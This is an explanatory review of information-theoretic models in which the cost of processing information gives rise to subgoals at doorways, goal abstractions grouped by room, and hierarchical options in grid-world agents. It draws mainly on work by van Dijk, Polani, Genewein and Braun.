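# How limited information processing gives rise to subgoals, abstraction and hierarchy in agents

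## What does it mean to say that information is costly to an agent?

A person walking to a particular desk in an office building can use the desk's address in parts. In the corridor, they only need to know which door to take. Once they are inside the room, that no longer matters, and they need to know which desk to go to. Suppose the corridor has four doors, each leading to a room with four desks. Picking out one of the sixteen desks takes four yes-or-no answers, but two are enough to choose the door, and the other two can wait until the person is inside.

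Some researchers in artificial life and machine learning have proposed that savings of this kind explain a good deal of how agents organise their behaviour. (An agent is anything that takes in the state of its surroundings and acts on it, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated walker in a maze.) If every bit of information an agent uses has a cost, the way of behaving well that uses the least information may have stages, with a break at the door. The agent may also treat two situations alike when telling them apart would improve its results too little to justify the extra information, or split one decision into a rough choice and a finer one. These features would follow from the cost of information, without anyone having to build them in.

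Two groups developed this idea at about the same time. At the University of Hertfordshire, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv asked in *What do You Want to do Today?* (2010) how much an agent needs to know about its own goal from one moment to the next. Van Dijk and Polani used the answer to explain subgoals in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), and van Dijk extended the approach to memory, layered decisions and the evolution of sensors in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013). At the Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen, Genewein and Braun derived abstraction from limited capacity in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013), and Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues added hierarchy in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015).

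### States, actions and goals

The Hertfordshire models describe the agent and its world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. In the building, a state could be the square of floor the person is standing on and an action a step north, east, south or west, with a reward of 1 for arriving at the desk and 0 for every other step. The Tübingen models mostly cover single decisions instead of sequences. In each decision, the agent sees a state w and picks one action a.

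A policy gives the probability p(a|w) that the agent takes action a in state w. It may be random, such as "go east nine times in ten, otherwise north" in a corridor. The utility U(w,a) of a single action is the reward it earns. In a sequence of actions, it is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a in state w and then follows its policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for every step after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching a desk ten steps away is worth about 0.39 now.

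A goal here is a label that picks one reward function out of a set, and Van Dijk and colleagues add a variable G to the model to represent it. The walls and available steps stay the same whichever desk the person wants to reach, and only the location of the reward changes. The model requires only that an organism's behaviour depends on the current goal, not that the organism carries an explicit picture of it.

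### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the desk is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, its location has an entropy of 2 bits. If it is behind the first door nine times in ten and behind the second the rest of the time, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits, because the location is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another:

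I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The choice among the sixteen desks has an entropy of 4 bits, and learning the right door leaves 2 bits, so door and desk share 2 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

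D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Someone who habitually uses all four doors equally often, but who today will certainly take the first, departs from habit by 2 bits. (It is not a true distance, since swapping p and q generally changes the answer.)

Mutual information is itself an average of such departures. Write p(a) for how often the agent takes action a overall, across all the states it meets. Then

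I(W;A) = Σ p(w) D(p(a|w)‖p(a))

where W is the state and A the action. This is the quantity that both groups treat as the agent's processing load. An agent that walks north whatever it sees has I(W;A) = 0, however sharp its eyes. An agent with a different response to every state has a high value. The measure leaves open what goes on inside: a reflex and a long deliberation that turn the same inputs into the same actions use the same number of bits.

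### The trade-off and its solution

An agent that wants reward but pays for information faces a trade-off, which van Dijk writes as a minimisation over policies:

minimise I(W;A) − β E[U(W,A)]

E[U(W,A)] is the expected utility, and the parameter β (beta) sets the weight of utility relative to information. The same expression can be used to find the least information an agent needs to reach a given level of utility, with a different β for each level.

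To solve it, one varies each probability p(a|w), subject to the probabilities in each state adding up to one, and looks for the point where small changes no longer help. For a single decision that condition is

log [p(a|w)/p(a)] = β U(w,a) − a constant for each state

and taking exponentials gives

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(β U(w,a)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) only makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy starts from the agent's overall habit p(a) and tilts it, in each state, towards the actions that pay there. If two actions are equally habitual and one is worth 1 more than the other, then β = 2 makes the better action about 7.4 times as likely.

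At very high β the tilt outweighs the habit, and the agent takes the best action in every state. Information still matters a little, because when several actions are equally good the agent settles on those it can share with other states. As β approaches zero the tilt disappears, p(a|w) becomes the same in every state, and the agent uses no information. Its policy approaches the one that earns the most reward among those that ignore the state, which need not be random. For example, a person who could not find out where the desk was would always try the most likely door.

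One difficulty remains, which is that the habit p(a) appears in the solution and also depends on it. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which comes from the theory of data compression, gets round this by iteration:

1. Start with any p(a) that gives every action some probability.
2. Compute p(a|w) for every state from the formula above.
3. Average these policies over the states, p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a|w), to get a new habit.
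4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For single decisions, this always converges on the best solution, as Genewein and colleagues note. Sequences are harder because the utility of a step depends on the policy the agent will follow later. Van Dijk therefore alternates the updates with value iteration, the standard method for recomputing long-run reward. He reports that the combined procedure converges well in practice, but that there is no proof it always does.

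In his grid-world example, an agent moves about an empty room of 7 by 14 cells and has to reach a goal cell. To perform as well as possible, it needs 0.35 bits of information per step if the goal is in the north-west corner and 1.19 bits if it is in the centre. When the goal is in the corner, north and west are both good moves from most cells, and in all of those cells the agent moves west with probability 5/8 and north with probability 3/8. These probabilities match its average behaviour in the cells in line with the corner, where only one direction works. Any other mixture would require more information without improving performance. The difference between the two goals is greater when the agent has no information at all. It can still get an expected utility of 0.67 by drifting north and west when the goal is in the corner, but only 0.13 by wandering when the goal is in the centre.

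### A price per bit

Dividing the trade-off by β and changing its sign leaves the solution as it was and makes the meaning of β plainer:

maximise E[U(W,A)] − (1/β) I(W;A)

Now 1/β is a price, the utility an agent gives up for each unit of information it uses. Genewein and colleagues state β in bits per "util", a unit of utility. At 10 bits per util a bit costs a tenth of a util, and at 1 bit per util it costs a whole one. A high β therefore means cheap information. (With the exponential function in the solution, the unit is strictly the nat, about 1.44 bits. Using powers of two instead gives bits.)

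Genewein and Braun give a two-task example that shows how the cost of information changes what an agent does. The agent faces each task half the time and can see which one it is. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third earns 0.7 in both. With β at 100, the agent always takes the action that earns 1, which requires one bit of information to tell the tasks apart. With β at 1, it always takes the third action, which earns 0.7 and requires no information.

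The agent switches from the specialist actions to the compromise when 1/β reaches about 0.55, which is 0.38 utils per bit. This is higher than the 0.3 utils the agent would gain from a full bit, because it can use less than a full bit. Near the changeover it takes the right specialist action about 86% of the time, which needs only about 0.4 bits. After subtracting the cost of that information, it has 0.7 utils left, the same as the compromise gives with no information.

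The limit on information can be described as a penalty on each bit or as a fixed capacity. With a fixed capacity, the agent is a channel from states to actions that can carry only so many bits, and 1/β is the utility it would gain per bit from a small increase in capacity. A third description relates bits to effort. Genewein and colleagues consider an agent that draws candidate actions from its habit and rejects them until one passes a test based on utility. The average number of draws grows at least exponentially with the divergence between habit and final policy, so a divergence of 2 bits requires at least four draws on average, and 10 bits requires at least 1,024.

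### The parsimony hypothesis

This mathematics doesn't explain why processing information should burden an agent, so the Hertfordshire group turns to biology. According to the parsimony hypothesis, as van Dijk states it, a species or agent is "under evolutionary pressure to degenerate sensory and cognitive capacity" it can do without, and so save energy. Cave fish that have lost their eyes are a standard example. Van Dijk pairs this with an opposite pressure to use any spare capacity. Together, the two pressures should push organisms towards the best performance possible for the information they process.

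The hypothesis concerns information that makes no difference to performance. It does not require a brain to store useful information compactly, and a brain may well store it many times over.

Sense organs and brains use a lot of energy. Van Dijk cites figures of about 10% of a resting fly's energy consumption for its eye and about 20% of a human's for the brain, which makes up only 2% of body mass according to the review *Neuroscience of Behavior*. There is also evidence that energy use rises with the number of bits carried. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensing cells in four species of fly and estimated their energy use from electrical measurements. In bright light the slowest cells carried about 200 bits per second and the fastest about 1,000. That fivefold gain came with a 25-fold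 rise in energy consumption. In the blowfly, each bit takes roughly seven million molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier.

So visual capacity that a fly does not use is very costly to it, which is the kind of pressure the hypothesis depends on. But these are costs of sensing. The models penalize an agent for I(W;A), which assumes that the bits it uses to choose actions are costly too.

### Options and hierarchy

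Reinforcement learning already had a way to describe behaviour that comes in stages, using what Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) called options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a routine with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. (The termination condition is also usually written as β, but it is unrelated to the β of the trade-off.) A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose between actions and longer routines in the same way.

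The rule for choosing among options is itself a policy, called the high-level policy, and it forms a hierarchy with the options. One choice, such as "through the second door", governs many smaller ones until the routine ends and the agent chooses again. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that this can reduce hundreds of steps to a handful of decisions.

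The definition doesn't specify which options an agent should have. Designers can supply them by hand, and many researchers have tried to discover them automatically, often by looking for bottleneck states such as doorways, through which many paths must pass. Klissarov and colleagues think it is still unclear what makes one such structure better than another. Most of the benefits they list concern learning and planning. A hierarchy can help an agent explore, work out which decisions led to a reward, and reuse old skills in new tasks. But an agent can always achieve the best possible reward by choosing only single actions, so once it has learned the best policy, keeping a hierarchy can't increase its reward. It could still have a reason to keep one if information is costly, because two policies that earn the same reward may need very different numbers of bits.

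## How can a change in the goal information an agent needs mark a subgoal?

An agent with several possible tasks, rather than just one, has to consider its goal as well as the state of the world when deciding what to do. Under the parsimony hypothesis, it should use as little information about that goal as its performance allows. Van Dijk and colleagues call this minimum the relevant goal information. It is usually far smaller than the number of bits that identify the goal, because most steps depend on only a small part of that information. The relevant goal information also changes during the task, and when an agent needs to know something about its goal that made no difference before, arguably one part of the task has ended and another has begun.

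### How much of its goal an agent uses

The policy p(a|w,g) now depends on the goal g as well as the state w. To find the relevant goal information, one searches over such policies and solves

minimise I(G;A|W) subject to E[U] ≥ C

where C is the utility the agent has to reach. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

I(G;A|W) = Σ p(w,g) D(p(a|w,g)‖p(a|w))

Here p(a|w) is the agent's habit in state w, meaning what it does there averaged over all its goals. The solution has the same form as the one for state information, except that each state has its own habit:

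p(a|w,g) = p(a|w) exp(β U(w,g,a)) / Z(w,g)

So the agent can behave quite differently in the corridor and in the kitchen without penalty, and is penalized only when its goal changes what it does in the same place.

The measure has to include the state because a goal often gives little information about an action unless the agent's location is also known. Suppose a corridor has one room on its east side and another directly opposite on its west side. A person is equally likely to want either room, and equally likely to enter from the north end or the south end. To reach the east room, they turn left if they came from the north and right if they came from the south. Knowing only which room they want doesn't help predict the turn, so I(G;A) is zero. But once we know which end they entered from, the goal determines the turn, so I(G;A|W) is 1 bit.

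Van Dijk calculated the relevant goal information for a grid world of connected rooms in which any free cell could be the goal. Identifying one cell among roughly 675 takes 9.4 bits, but an optimal agent uses only 1.06 bits of goal information per step on average. It could never use more than 2 bits, since it has only four moves to choose from. A working memory of exactly 1.06 bits would be too small in the cells where the agent needs more than the average.

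An agent that accepts slightly worse results can manage with even less goal information. In a smaller world of six rooms, van Dijk and colleagues found that half the goal information needed for the best performance was enough to get close to 90% of that performance.

They also broke the total down by cell. The agent needs the most goal information near the centre of the world, where the goal could lie in any direction. It needs less in outlying cells, where most goals lie in the same direction, and next to walls, where it has fewer useful moves to choose from. In a doorway only two moves make sense, so the agent often needs less information there than in the surrounding cells. The information needed peaks locally some way in front of the doorways, particularly where the routes between different doorways cross.

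To find the stages of a task, we need to know which information the agent uses at each point, as well as how much. An agent that uses 1 bit at each of two junctions could be using the same bit both times or a different one. In an example from the 2010 paper, a foraging bee at first has to consider only which patch of flowers it is flying to, and once there, it has to consider the individual flowers. Even if both choices took the same number of bits, the change in which information the bee needs would separate the two stages.

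### Loading and dropping information

Van Dijk pictures an agent with a complete, permanent record of its goal and a small working memory that holds the part it is using. New goal information has to go from the record into working memory when the agent first needs it, and can leave when it no longer matters. His thesis measures both movements for each state w:

loaded: I(G;A_t|E_(t−1),w)

dropped: I(G;E_(t−1)|A_t,w)

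E_(t−1) stands for all the agent's states and actions up to the previous step. The loaded information is what someone who has followed the agent from the start learns about the goal from its current action. Anything they could already tell about the goal from the route adds nothing, since the agent could have kept it in working memory. The dropped information is what they can tell about the goal from the route so far but not from the current state and action.

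An earlier version in the 2010 paper considered only past actions, over sequences of up to five steps, and did not measure dropped information. It still distinguished cells that look the same in a map of total goal information. For example, two of the cells where the agent needs the most goal information differ clearly in how much of it is new, and the one in front of a doorway has the sharper transition.

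To calculate these quantities, one plays the part of an observer who knows the agent's policy and guesses its goal from its behaviour. The observer begins with every goal equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each step:

p(g|e_k) ∝ p(a_k|w_k,g) p(g|e_(k−1))

Suppose an agent has one of two goals, and in some cell it goes west nine times in ten if it has the first goal and three times in ten if it has the second. If the observer initially considers the goals equally likely, seeing the agent go west makes the first goal three times as likely as the second and reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. How the world responds to the action doesn't affect the calculation, because the walls are the same for every goal.

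Van Dijk samples many combinations of goal, route and action at a cell and averages the observer's uncertainty before and after the action. The difference between the two averages is the loaded information. The calculation for dropped information is similar, but it compares an observer who has seen the whole route with one who has seen only the current state and action.

On average, the agent never loads more than its relevant goal information, because its policy depends only on the current state and goal, and knowing its past can make its next action easier to predict but not harder. If it loads less on average, the difference is goal information that its earlier steps had already revealed.

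### Two small mazes

The measures are easiest to understand in mazes small enough to work out by hand. In a tree-shaped maze, the agent turns left or right at each of two junctions and arrives at one of four equally likely goals. At the start it has no past, so it has no goal information to drop, and it loads 1 bit to choose a side. If it goes left, two goals remain at the second junction, and it loads another bit to choose between them.

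The dropped information is zero at this point, even though the agent has already used the first bit to choose between left and right. An agent at the left-hand junction must have turned left, so its position already reveals everything about the goal that its route could. The office building with four doors and sixteen desks is the same kind of tree. A person loads 2 bits on entering the room and, by this measure, drops none.

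An agent can drop information only if different routes lead to the same state. For example, a caretaker has to inspect one of two parallel passages, which meet in a hall, and then deliver a parcel to one of two rooms off the hall. The caretaker earns a reward of 1 for walking through the right passage and 1 for entering the right room. The goal specifies the passage and the room, each chosen independently with equal odds. In the hall, the caretaker's position doesn't reveal which passage they used. Their route reveals the passage bit, and their next move reveals the room bit. The caretaker therefore loads 1 bit and drops 1 bit in the hall, as one would expect where one task ends and another starts.

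Suppose the caretaker also switches off the lights in the passage while walking through it, and the state of the world includes which lights are off. The rewards and the best route stay the same, but the hall becomes two states, one for each dark passage, and only one route leads to each. The maze now has the same structure as the tree. The caretaker still loads 1 bit in the hall but drops nothing, because the lights reveal what only the route revealed before.

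So the amount of dropped information depends on how someone describes the states, even when the agent's behaviour is identical. Loaded information does not depend on the description, because E already includes anything about the past that the state might record.

The designer of the model can't always leave such a record out. If the caretaker gets the whole payment at the end, the reward for the last step depends on which passage they took earlier. The state in a Markov decision process has to include whatever the reward depends on, so it must include the record, and the dropped bit disappears. Paying the same wages later would therefore remove half of the transition.

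The measure also keeps counting the caretaker's dropped bit after the hall. At every later step, the route still shows which passage the caretaker took but the current action doesn't, so the measure stays at 1. The rise from 0 to 1 marks the transition. If the agent uses a bit early, ignores it for a while and then needs it again, the measure would also count that bit as dropped in the meantime, although a sensible working memory would have kept it.

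### Six rooms

Van Dijk applied both measures to a world of six rooms joined by doorways, with every free cell a possible goal. The agent loads and drops a lot of information around the doorways. As in the office building, the choice of doorway stops mattering there and the goal's position within the room starts to matter. (Van Dijk suggests this may be connected to experiments in which people forget things as they walk through a door.) Unlike in the tree, routes from many starting points pass through the same doorway, so the agent's position reveals less of what its route has shown.

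The agent also loads information at points inside the rooms where the lines between different doorways cross, but there is no matching peak in dropped information. At a crossing, an agent leaving a room needs to know which doorway to take, but it has not yet finished leaving. Van Dijk therefore treats doorways and crossing points as two kinds of transition, which can be distinguished by the agent's use of information alone.

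His maps multiply both measures by p(w), the share of time the agent spends in each cell. This makes sense if the aim is to show how much each cell contributes to the total information moving in and out of working memory. But it also means that cells stand out partly because the agent visits them often, and doorways are among the most visited cells in any world made of rooms. Visit frequency can't explain the whole pattern, because p(w) is the same in both maps and the crossing points are prominent in only one. It could explain some of the doorways' prominence, and maps without the weighting would show how much.

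The size of a transition is also a limited guide to its importance, because the measures count the bits behind a decision, not how much reward depends on it. An agent that has to perform as well as possible must load a bit that saves it a single step, just as it must load one that saves it fifty.

### Keeping options open and hiding the goal

An agent that limits its use of goal information tends to take the same action whatever its goal is. If going north suits every goal and going east suits only some, the agent can always go north and ignore its goal for now. Van Dijk and colleagues interpret this behaviour in two ways.

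According to the first, the agent follows a strategy of least commitment, a term from research on automated planning. It picks actions that are good for as many goals as possible. If its goal changed halfway, the steps it had already taken would be more likely to suit the new goal too. On this view, a crossing point is where the agent can no longer put off choosing a room. Van Dijk and colleagues see a link with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe, which also leads agents to keep their options open. They acknowledge that delay can be dangerous, as when a driver leaves a turn to the last moment, but they assume that the rewards already reflect such risks.

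The second interpretation relies on the symmetry of mutual information: the goal provides as many bits about the action as the action provides about the goal. An agent that uses as little goal information as possible therefore reveals as little as possible about its goal to an observer, as if it were hiding its intentions. On this view, crossing points stand out because the agent's turn there shows the observer which rooms are not its goal.

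In both cases the benefit is a by-product, because in this model the goal never changes during a trip and there is no observer for the agent to deceive. The concealment is also limited, because I(G;A|W) describes an observer who sees one step and remembers nothing. By the chain rule for information, an observer who remembers the whole route learns the sum of the information loaded at every step.

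That sum can't be small if the goal makes a large difference to where the agent ends up. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for an agent that picks one of several options and follows it. The information its actions carry about the option, added up over the steps, is at least as much as its final position carries. But even a perfect observer can't tell apart goals that lead to the same behaviour. According to a proof in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), a complete route reveals at most which class of goals the agent has, where goals belong to the same class if they call for the same policy in every situation that can arise. An agent that uses as little goal information as possible can thus delay revealing its goal, but can't avoid revealing it if different goals require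 different behaviour.

### Comparison with bottleneck states

By 2010 researchers had several ways to find bottleneck states. According to *Hyperbolic Embeddings for Learning Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Stolle and Precup chose the states that the agent visited most. Other methods look for states that are common on successful trips and rare on failed ones. Graph methods start from a map of which states lead to which. They may divide the map into well-connected regions with few links between them and choose the states on the borders. Şimşek and Barto used betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other states run through a given state, and chose states with higher betweenness than any nearby state.

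In worlds made of rooms, graph methods and the informational method both identify doorways as subgoals. According to Van Dijk, the agent's past tends to stop mattering where the agent passes from one well-connected region to another, and graph methods look for these same places. This agreement supports the informational account, because its formulas don't refer to doorways or the shape of the map.

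Outside such worlds, the methods can disagree. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, give the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at the end of either arm. Every cell lies on the only path to some goal, so every cell is a bottleneck state and the label doesn't help pick out subgoals. The agent needs to know its goal only at the junction, and they conclude that goal information gives a smaller set of subgoals.

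This argument works well against visit counts but less well against betweenness. If the stem and both arms of the T are ten cells long, 300 pairs of cells have a shortest path through the junction. The number is 189 for the next cell down the stem, and it keeps falling towards the end of the maze. The junction is the only local peak, so betweenness picks out the same cell as goal information does.

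A more basic difference, as Modhe and colleagues describe it, is that bottleneck states belong to the environment and how it is connected, while informational subgoals are closer to what the agent knows and can act on. If every trip in a two-room world has the same goal cell, the doorway is still a bottleneck, but the agent has no goal information to use, so there can be no goal-information transitions.

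In the taxi problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, whether relevant goal information marks a subgoal depends on what counts as the goal. A taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. Methods based on betweenness find the pickup as a subgoal, according to *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the usual version of the problem, the destination is part of the state and the goal is always to deliver the passenger, so the relevant goal information is zero throughout and the pickup does not stand out. If we treat the destination as the goal instead, the pickup becomes a clear transition, because only then does the destination start to affect where the taxi goes.

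This dependence on goals has a drawback. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) points out that when a method looks for states where the best action differs between tasks, its results depend heavily on the set of tasks. Such a method can't handle a single task, and nearly every state may qualify if the tasks have few best actions in common. Relevant goal information has the same problems, although the loaded measure is less prone to the last one because it leaves out goal information that the agent has already used. The paper also criticises many bottleneck methods for picking out states where a wrong move does little harm because the agent can turn back. Nothing in the informational measures prevents this either.

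The two approaches also require different inputs. Computing betweenness requires a map of the states and takes time that grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of links between them. The informational measures require a finished policy for every goal. In a world of 675 cells where any cell can be the goal, that means first solving more than 450,000 combinations of state and goal.

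### From transitions to options

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* moved from describing subgoals to using them. Van Dijk and Polani use the term "transition states" for the places where new goal information comes into play, and interpret them as subgoals for the whole family of tasks. They then build options from these states automatically, which gives the agent a hierarchical policy. The options stop at transition states, so the agent can follow one routine for as long as its current goal information is enough, and choose again when it needs more.

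The abstract of the 2011 paper gives faster learning and skill transfer as the usual reasons for constructing subgoals, but it reports no measurement of either. These subgoals could hardly speed up learning of the tasks they come from, because calculating them requires already having good policies for those tasks. They could still help with new goals in the same world, or in a new world that resembles it. That would need testing, since a hierarchy that fits a problem badly can slow learning, as Klissarov and colleagues note. Goyal and colleagues later implemented the idea with neural networks and tested it on new mazes, though they used the transitions to guide exploration rather than as subgoals for options.

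### Does the approach avoid a designer's assumptions?

Van Dijk and colleagues present their account as more fundamental than the bottleneck methods. They argue that each of those methods starts with a designer's view of what makes a good subgoal and then searches for states that match it. Their own account starts from the parsimony hypothesis, and they write that "we do not need any of the assumptions made in the engineering solutions". Van Dijk's thesis likewise attributes all the effects it reports to limits on information alone.

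The claim is right that nobody designed the model to look for doorways, crossings or any other feature of the map. The researchers penalized the agent for using goal information, and these places stood out when they examined how the agent used it. A single principle also accounts for both doorways and crossings and distinguishes between them, which a method that looks only for narrow passages would not do.

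But the designer still has to decide which goals are possible and how likely each one is. In these experiments every free cell was equally likely to be the goal, which spreads the goals evenly over the rooms and makes the doorways matter. The designer also has to decide what belongs to the state and what belongs to the goal. This choice can add or remove a transition without any change in behaviour, as in the examples of the lights in the passage and the taxi's destination.

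The relative cost of different kinds of information is another choice. An agent has to look at the world as well as consult its goal, and a policy that saves on one may use more of the other. Van Dijk combines them in a single cost,

α I(W;A|G) + (1−α) I(G;A|W)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of state information. When the agent performs as well as possible, he finds, it needs the same amount of each whatever α is. When it settles for less, it can use a more precise view of the world in place of a more detailed idea of its goal, or the other way round. The maps of doorways and crossings come from policies that economise on goal information and treat looking as free.

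It is also unclear how large a transition has to be to mark a subgoal. A hierarchy needs a definite list of subgoals, but the informational measures vary by degree. The 2010 definition refers to a significant change, and the parsimony hypothesis doesn't provide a cut-off. Older methods have the same difficulty. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one that depends on a well-chosen threshold for how new the states beyond a subgoal are, and notes that betweenness requires a choice of how far around each state to look.

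Modhe and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of goals. Their agent creates its own options to reach many different places reliably. Its subgoals are the states where it needs information about which option it is following. They still had to fix each option's length at 30 steps and choose β by testing several values on a set of practice mazes.

Another reservation is that the model penalises the agent for the goal information behind each action, but not for loading or dropping that information. The agent has no working memory in the mathematical model, and its policy p(a|w,g) can depend on the complete goal at every step. Van Dijk and colleagues found the transitions afterwards, in the behaviour of an agent that had no reason to make them few or sharp. This makes the doorway result more striking, but it also means that the agent isn't pursuing subgoals in any sense beyond using different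 information at different times. To find out how a small memory affects the way an agent represents its goals, van Dijk had to add a memory limit to the model, as a narrow channel between the goal and the action.

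## How does a narrow goal memory divide the world into regions and routes?

An agent that uses as little goal information as possible tends to keep to a few shared routes, even without a limit on its memory. Van Dijk computed the optimal policy that uses the least goal information in a grid world of about 675 cells, then calculated how often the agent is in each cell. The busiest cells form a lattice of straight paths in line with the doorways. Under a policy of choosing evenly among all the best moves, the agent's trips spread more widely over the rooms. Both policies reach every goal in the fewest possible steps, so the lattice comes only from how the agent chooses between equally good moves.

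The lattice follows from the definition of I(G;A|W), which penalises the agent only where different goals lead it to act differently in the same cell. Minimising goal information therefore makes the behaviour for different goals as similar as the required performance allows.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals. One is due north, so the best move is a step north. The other is to the north-east, so north and east are equally good. If the agent picks evenly among the best moves, its choice uses 0.31 bits of goal information. If it always steps north from here, it uses no goal information and can still reach either goal just as quickly.

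A doorway has the same effect for all the goals in a room, because every trip into the room has to pass through it. Trips to many different cells can therefore share a path up to the door. In their smaller world, van Dijk and colleagues saw trips run from one crossing point between doorways to the next.

Van Dijk calls this ritualised behaviour. It doesn't make the agent's path any longer here, because a grid with four possible moves usually offers several equally short routes. Where only one route is shortest, an agent that has to perform perfectly can't switch to a more commonly used one.

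### A few labels for many goals

To model a small memory directly, van Dijk put a variable G′ with only a few values between the goal and the action. Each value is a label that the agent could remember in place of its exact goal. The information bottleneck method finds the best way to share out the goals among the labels:

minimise I(G;G′) subject to I(G′;A|W) ≥ C

Here I(G;G′) is how much the label reveals about the goal, and I(G′;A|W) is how much it reveals about the action when the agent's position is known. The solution is

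p(g′|g) = p(g′) exp(−β Σ p(w) D(p(a|w,g)‖p(a|w,g′))) / Z(g)

where p(a|w,g′) is the average policy for the goals that share the label g′. (In this formula, β weighs the information about actions against compression, and reward does not appear.) A goal tends to get the label whose other goals call for the most similar moves, averaged over all the cells.

This favours grouping goals by room. If two desks are in the same room, the best moves towards them are usually the same from anywhere outside it, because both routes go through the door. The best moves differ mainly inside the room, where the agent spends only part of its time. If the desks are in different rooms, the best moves differ in many more places.

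Van Dijk solved the problem for a six-room world with three, four, five and six labels, and set C as high as possible. Each goal gets exactly one label, and the goals that share a label form a connected region. The borders between regions tend to fall at doorways. Six labels match the six rooms closely, and with three labels the regions still mostly follow the walls. Four or five labels fit less well, since six rooms can't be divided equally among them.

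Six labels can carry about 2.6 bits, which is more than the 2 bits the agent could use in any one step but not enough to find the goal reliably. The label stays the same for the whole trip, so an agent that remembers only the room has nothing to guide it to the goal once inside.

Van Dijk calculated the labels from the policy of an agent that knows its exact goal. The regions show which distinctions a small memory should keep, but he did not simulate an agent with such a memory, so they don't show how well that agent would perform.

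### How many regions are natural?

To judge how many labels suit a given world, van Dijk divides the information they carry by the most they could carry:

I(G;G′) / log₂|G′|

where |G′| is the number of labels. A ratio of 1 means that no capacity goes to waste. In his worlds with four, six and nine rooms, the ratio peaks when there are as many labels as rooms. But in a six-room world whose rooms differ in size, it peaks at seven labels. The extra label splits the large north-eastern room in two.

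This happens because the ratio depends only on how evenly the agent uses its labels. When each goal has exactly one label, I(G;G′) equals the entropy of the labels, which is highest when they are all equally likely. If every cell is equally likely to be the goal, the labels are equally likely only when their regions are the same size. Suppose five rooms are the same size and the sixth is twice as large. One label per room gives a ratio of about 0.976. Splitting the large room in half gives seven equal regions and a ratio of 1.

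Six equal bands drawn straight through the rooms would also score 1, so the ratio alone can't detect walls. The walls have their effect earlier, when the bottleneck method groups goals by the moves they call for. The ratio also varies little with the number of labels, and the scale of van Dijk's plots runs only from 0.97 to 1.

Van Dijk suggests that the labels that make the best use of capacity provide a natural abstraction of the environment. If so, the natural abstraction depends on the agent's goals as well as on the building. If nine goals in ten were in the kitchen, the agent would use its memory more fully by dividing up the kitchen and lumping some of the other rooms together, though few people would divide the building that way.

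### Regions that ignore walls

A goal can also guide an agent by helping it interpret its position. In Van Dijk's example of taking the stairs, knowing which floor you are on helps you choose between up and down only if you have some idea of the floor you want. To study this role, he uses a separate label, G″, and requires I(W;A|G″) to be high. This is the amount of information the agent's position gives about its action once the label is known.

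In a nine-room world with four to seven labels, the regions extend through the walls into neighbouring rooms. They are spread roughly evenly around the middle of the world, and when there are enough labels, small regions also appear in the middle. Van Dijk interprets the regions as a global frame of reference, like a compass, that indicates roughly where the goal lies and ignores local obstacles. The regions depend on the available actions, because moves such as north and east define the directions, so he expects other actions to produce other regions. If the same action had different results in different places, there might be no useful regions.

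The chain rule for information shows how close this problem is to the earlier one:

I(W;A|G″) = I(G″;A|W) + I(W;A) − I(G″;A)

The labels don't affect I(W;A), so only the last term makes a difference. It penalizes labels that predict the agent's moves without knowledge of its position. It isn't obvious from this why the walls should stop mattering. Van Dijk bases the compass interpretation on maps and an informal argument, though he reports that the pattern recurs in his other worlds.

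### Trading one kind of information for another

Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the goal can partly replace each other when an agent settles for less than the best performance. When van Dijk gives state information a weight of α and goal information a weight of 1−α, the best policy is

p(a|w,g) = p(a|g)^α p(a|w)^(1−α) exp(β U(w,g,a)) / Z(w,g)

The agent starts from a blend of what it usually does for this goal, across all places, and what it usually does in this place, across all goals. If using information about the world is heavily penalized, α is high and the agent relies more on its habit for the goal. If using information about the goal is heavily penalized, it relies more on its habit for the place.

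Van Dijk and colleagues found in 2010 that policies using more goal information generally use more state information too, which limits how far one can replace the other.

The technical notes in the thesis misprint this solution and several related ones. They give the utility term as −βU, which would make the agent prefer its worst actions. But the derivatives on the same pages lead to +βU. The notes also swap the exponents of the two habits and omit the −β in the formula for labels.

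### Rooms without goals

An agent may also form rooms when it has no goal and only has to keep track of where it is. Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Space Emerges from What We Know*, let an agent replace its true location S with an approximate one, S*, and solve

minimise I(S;S*) subject to E[d(S,S*)] ≤ D

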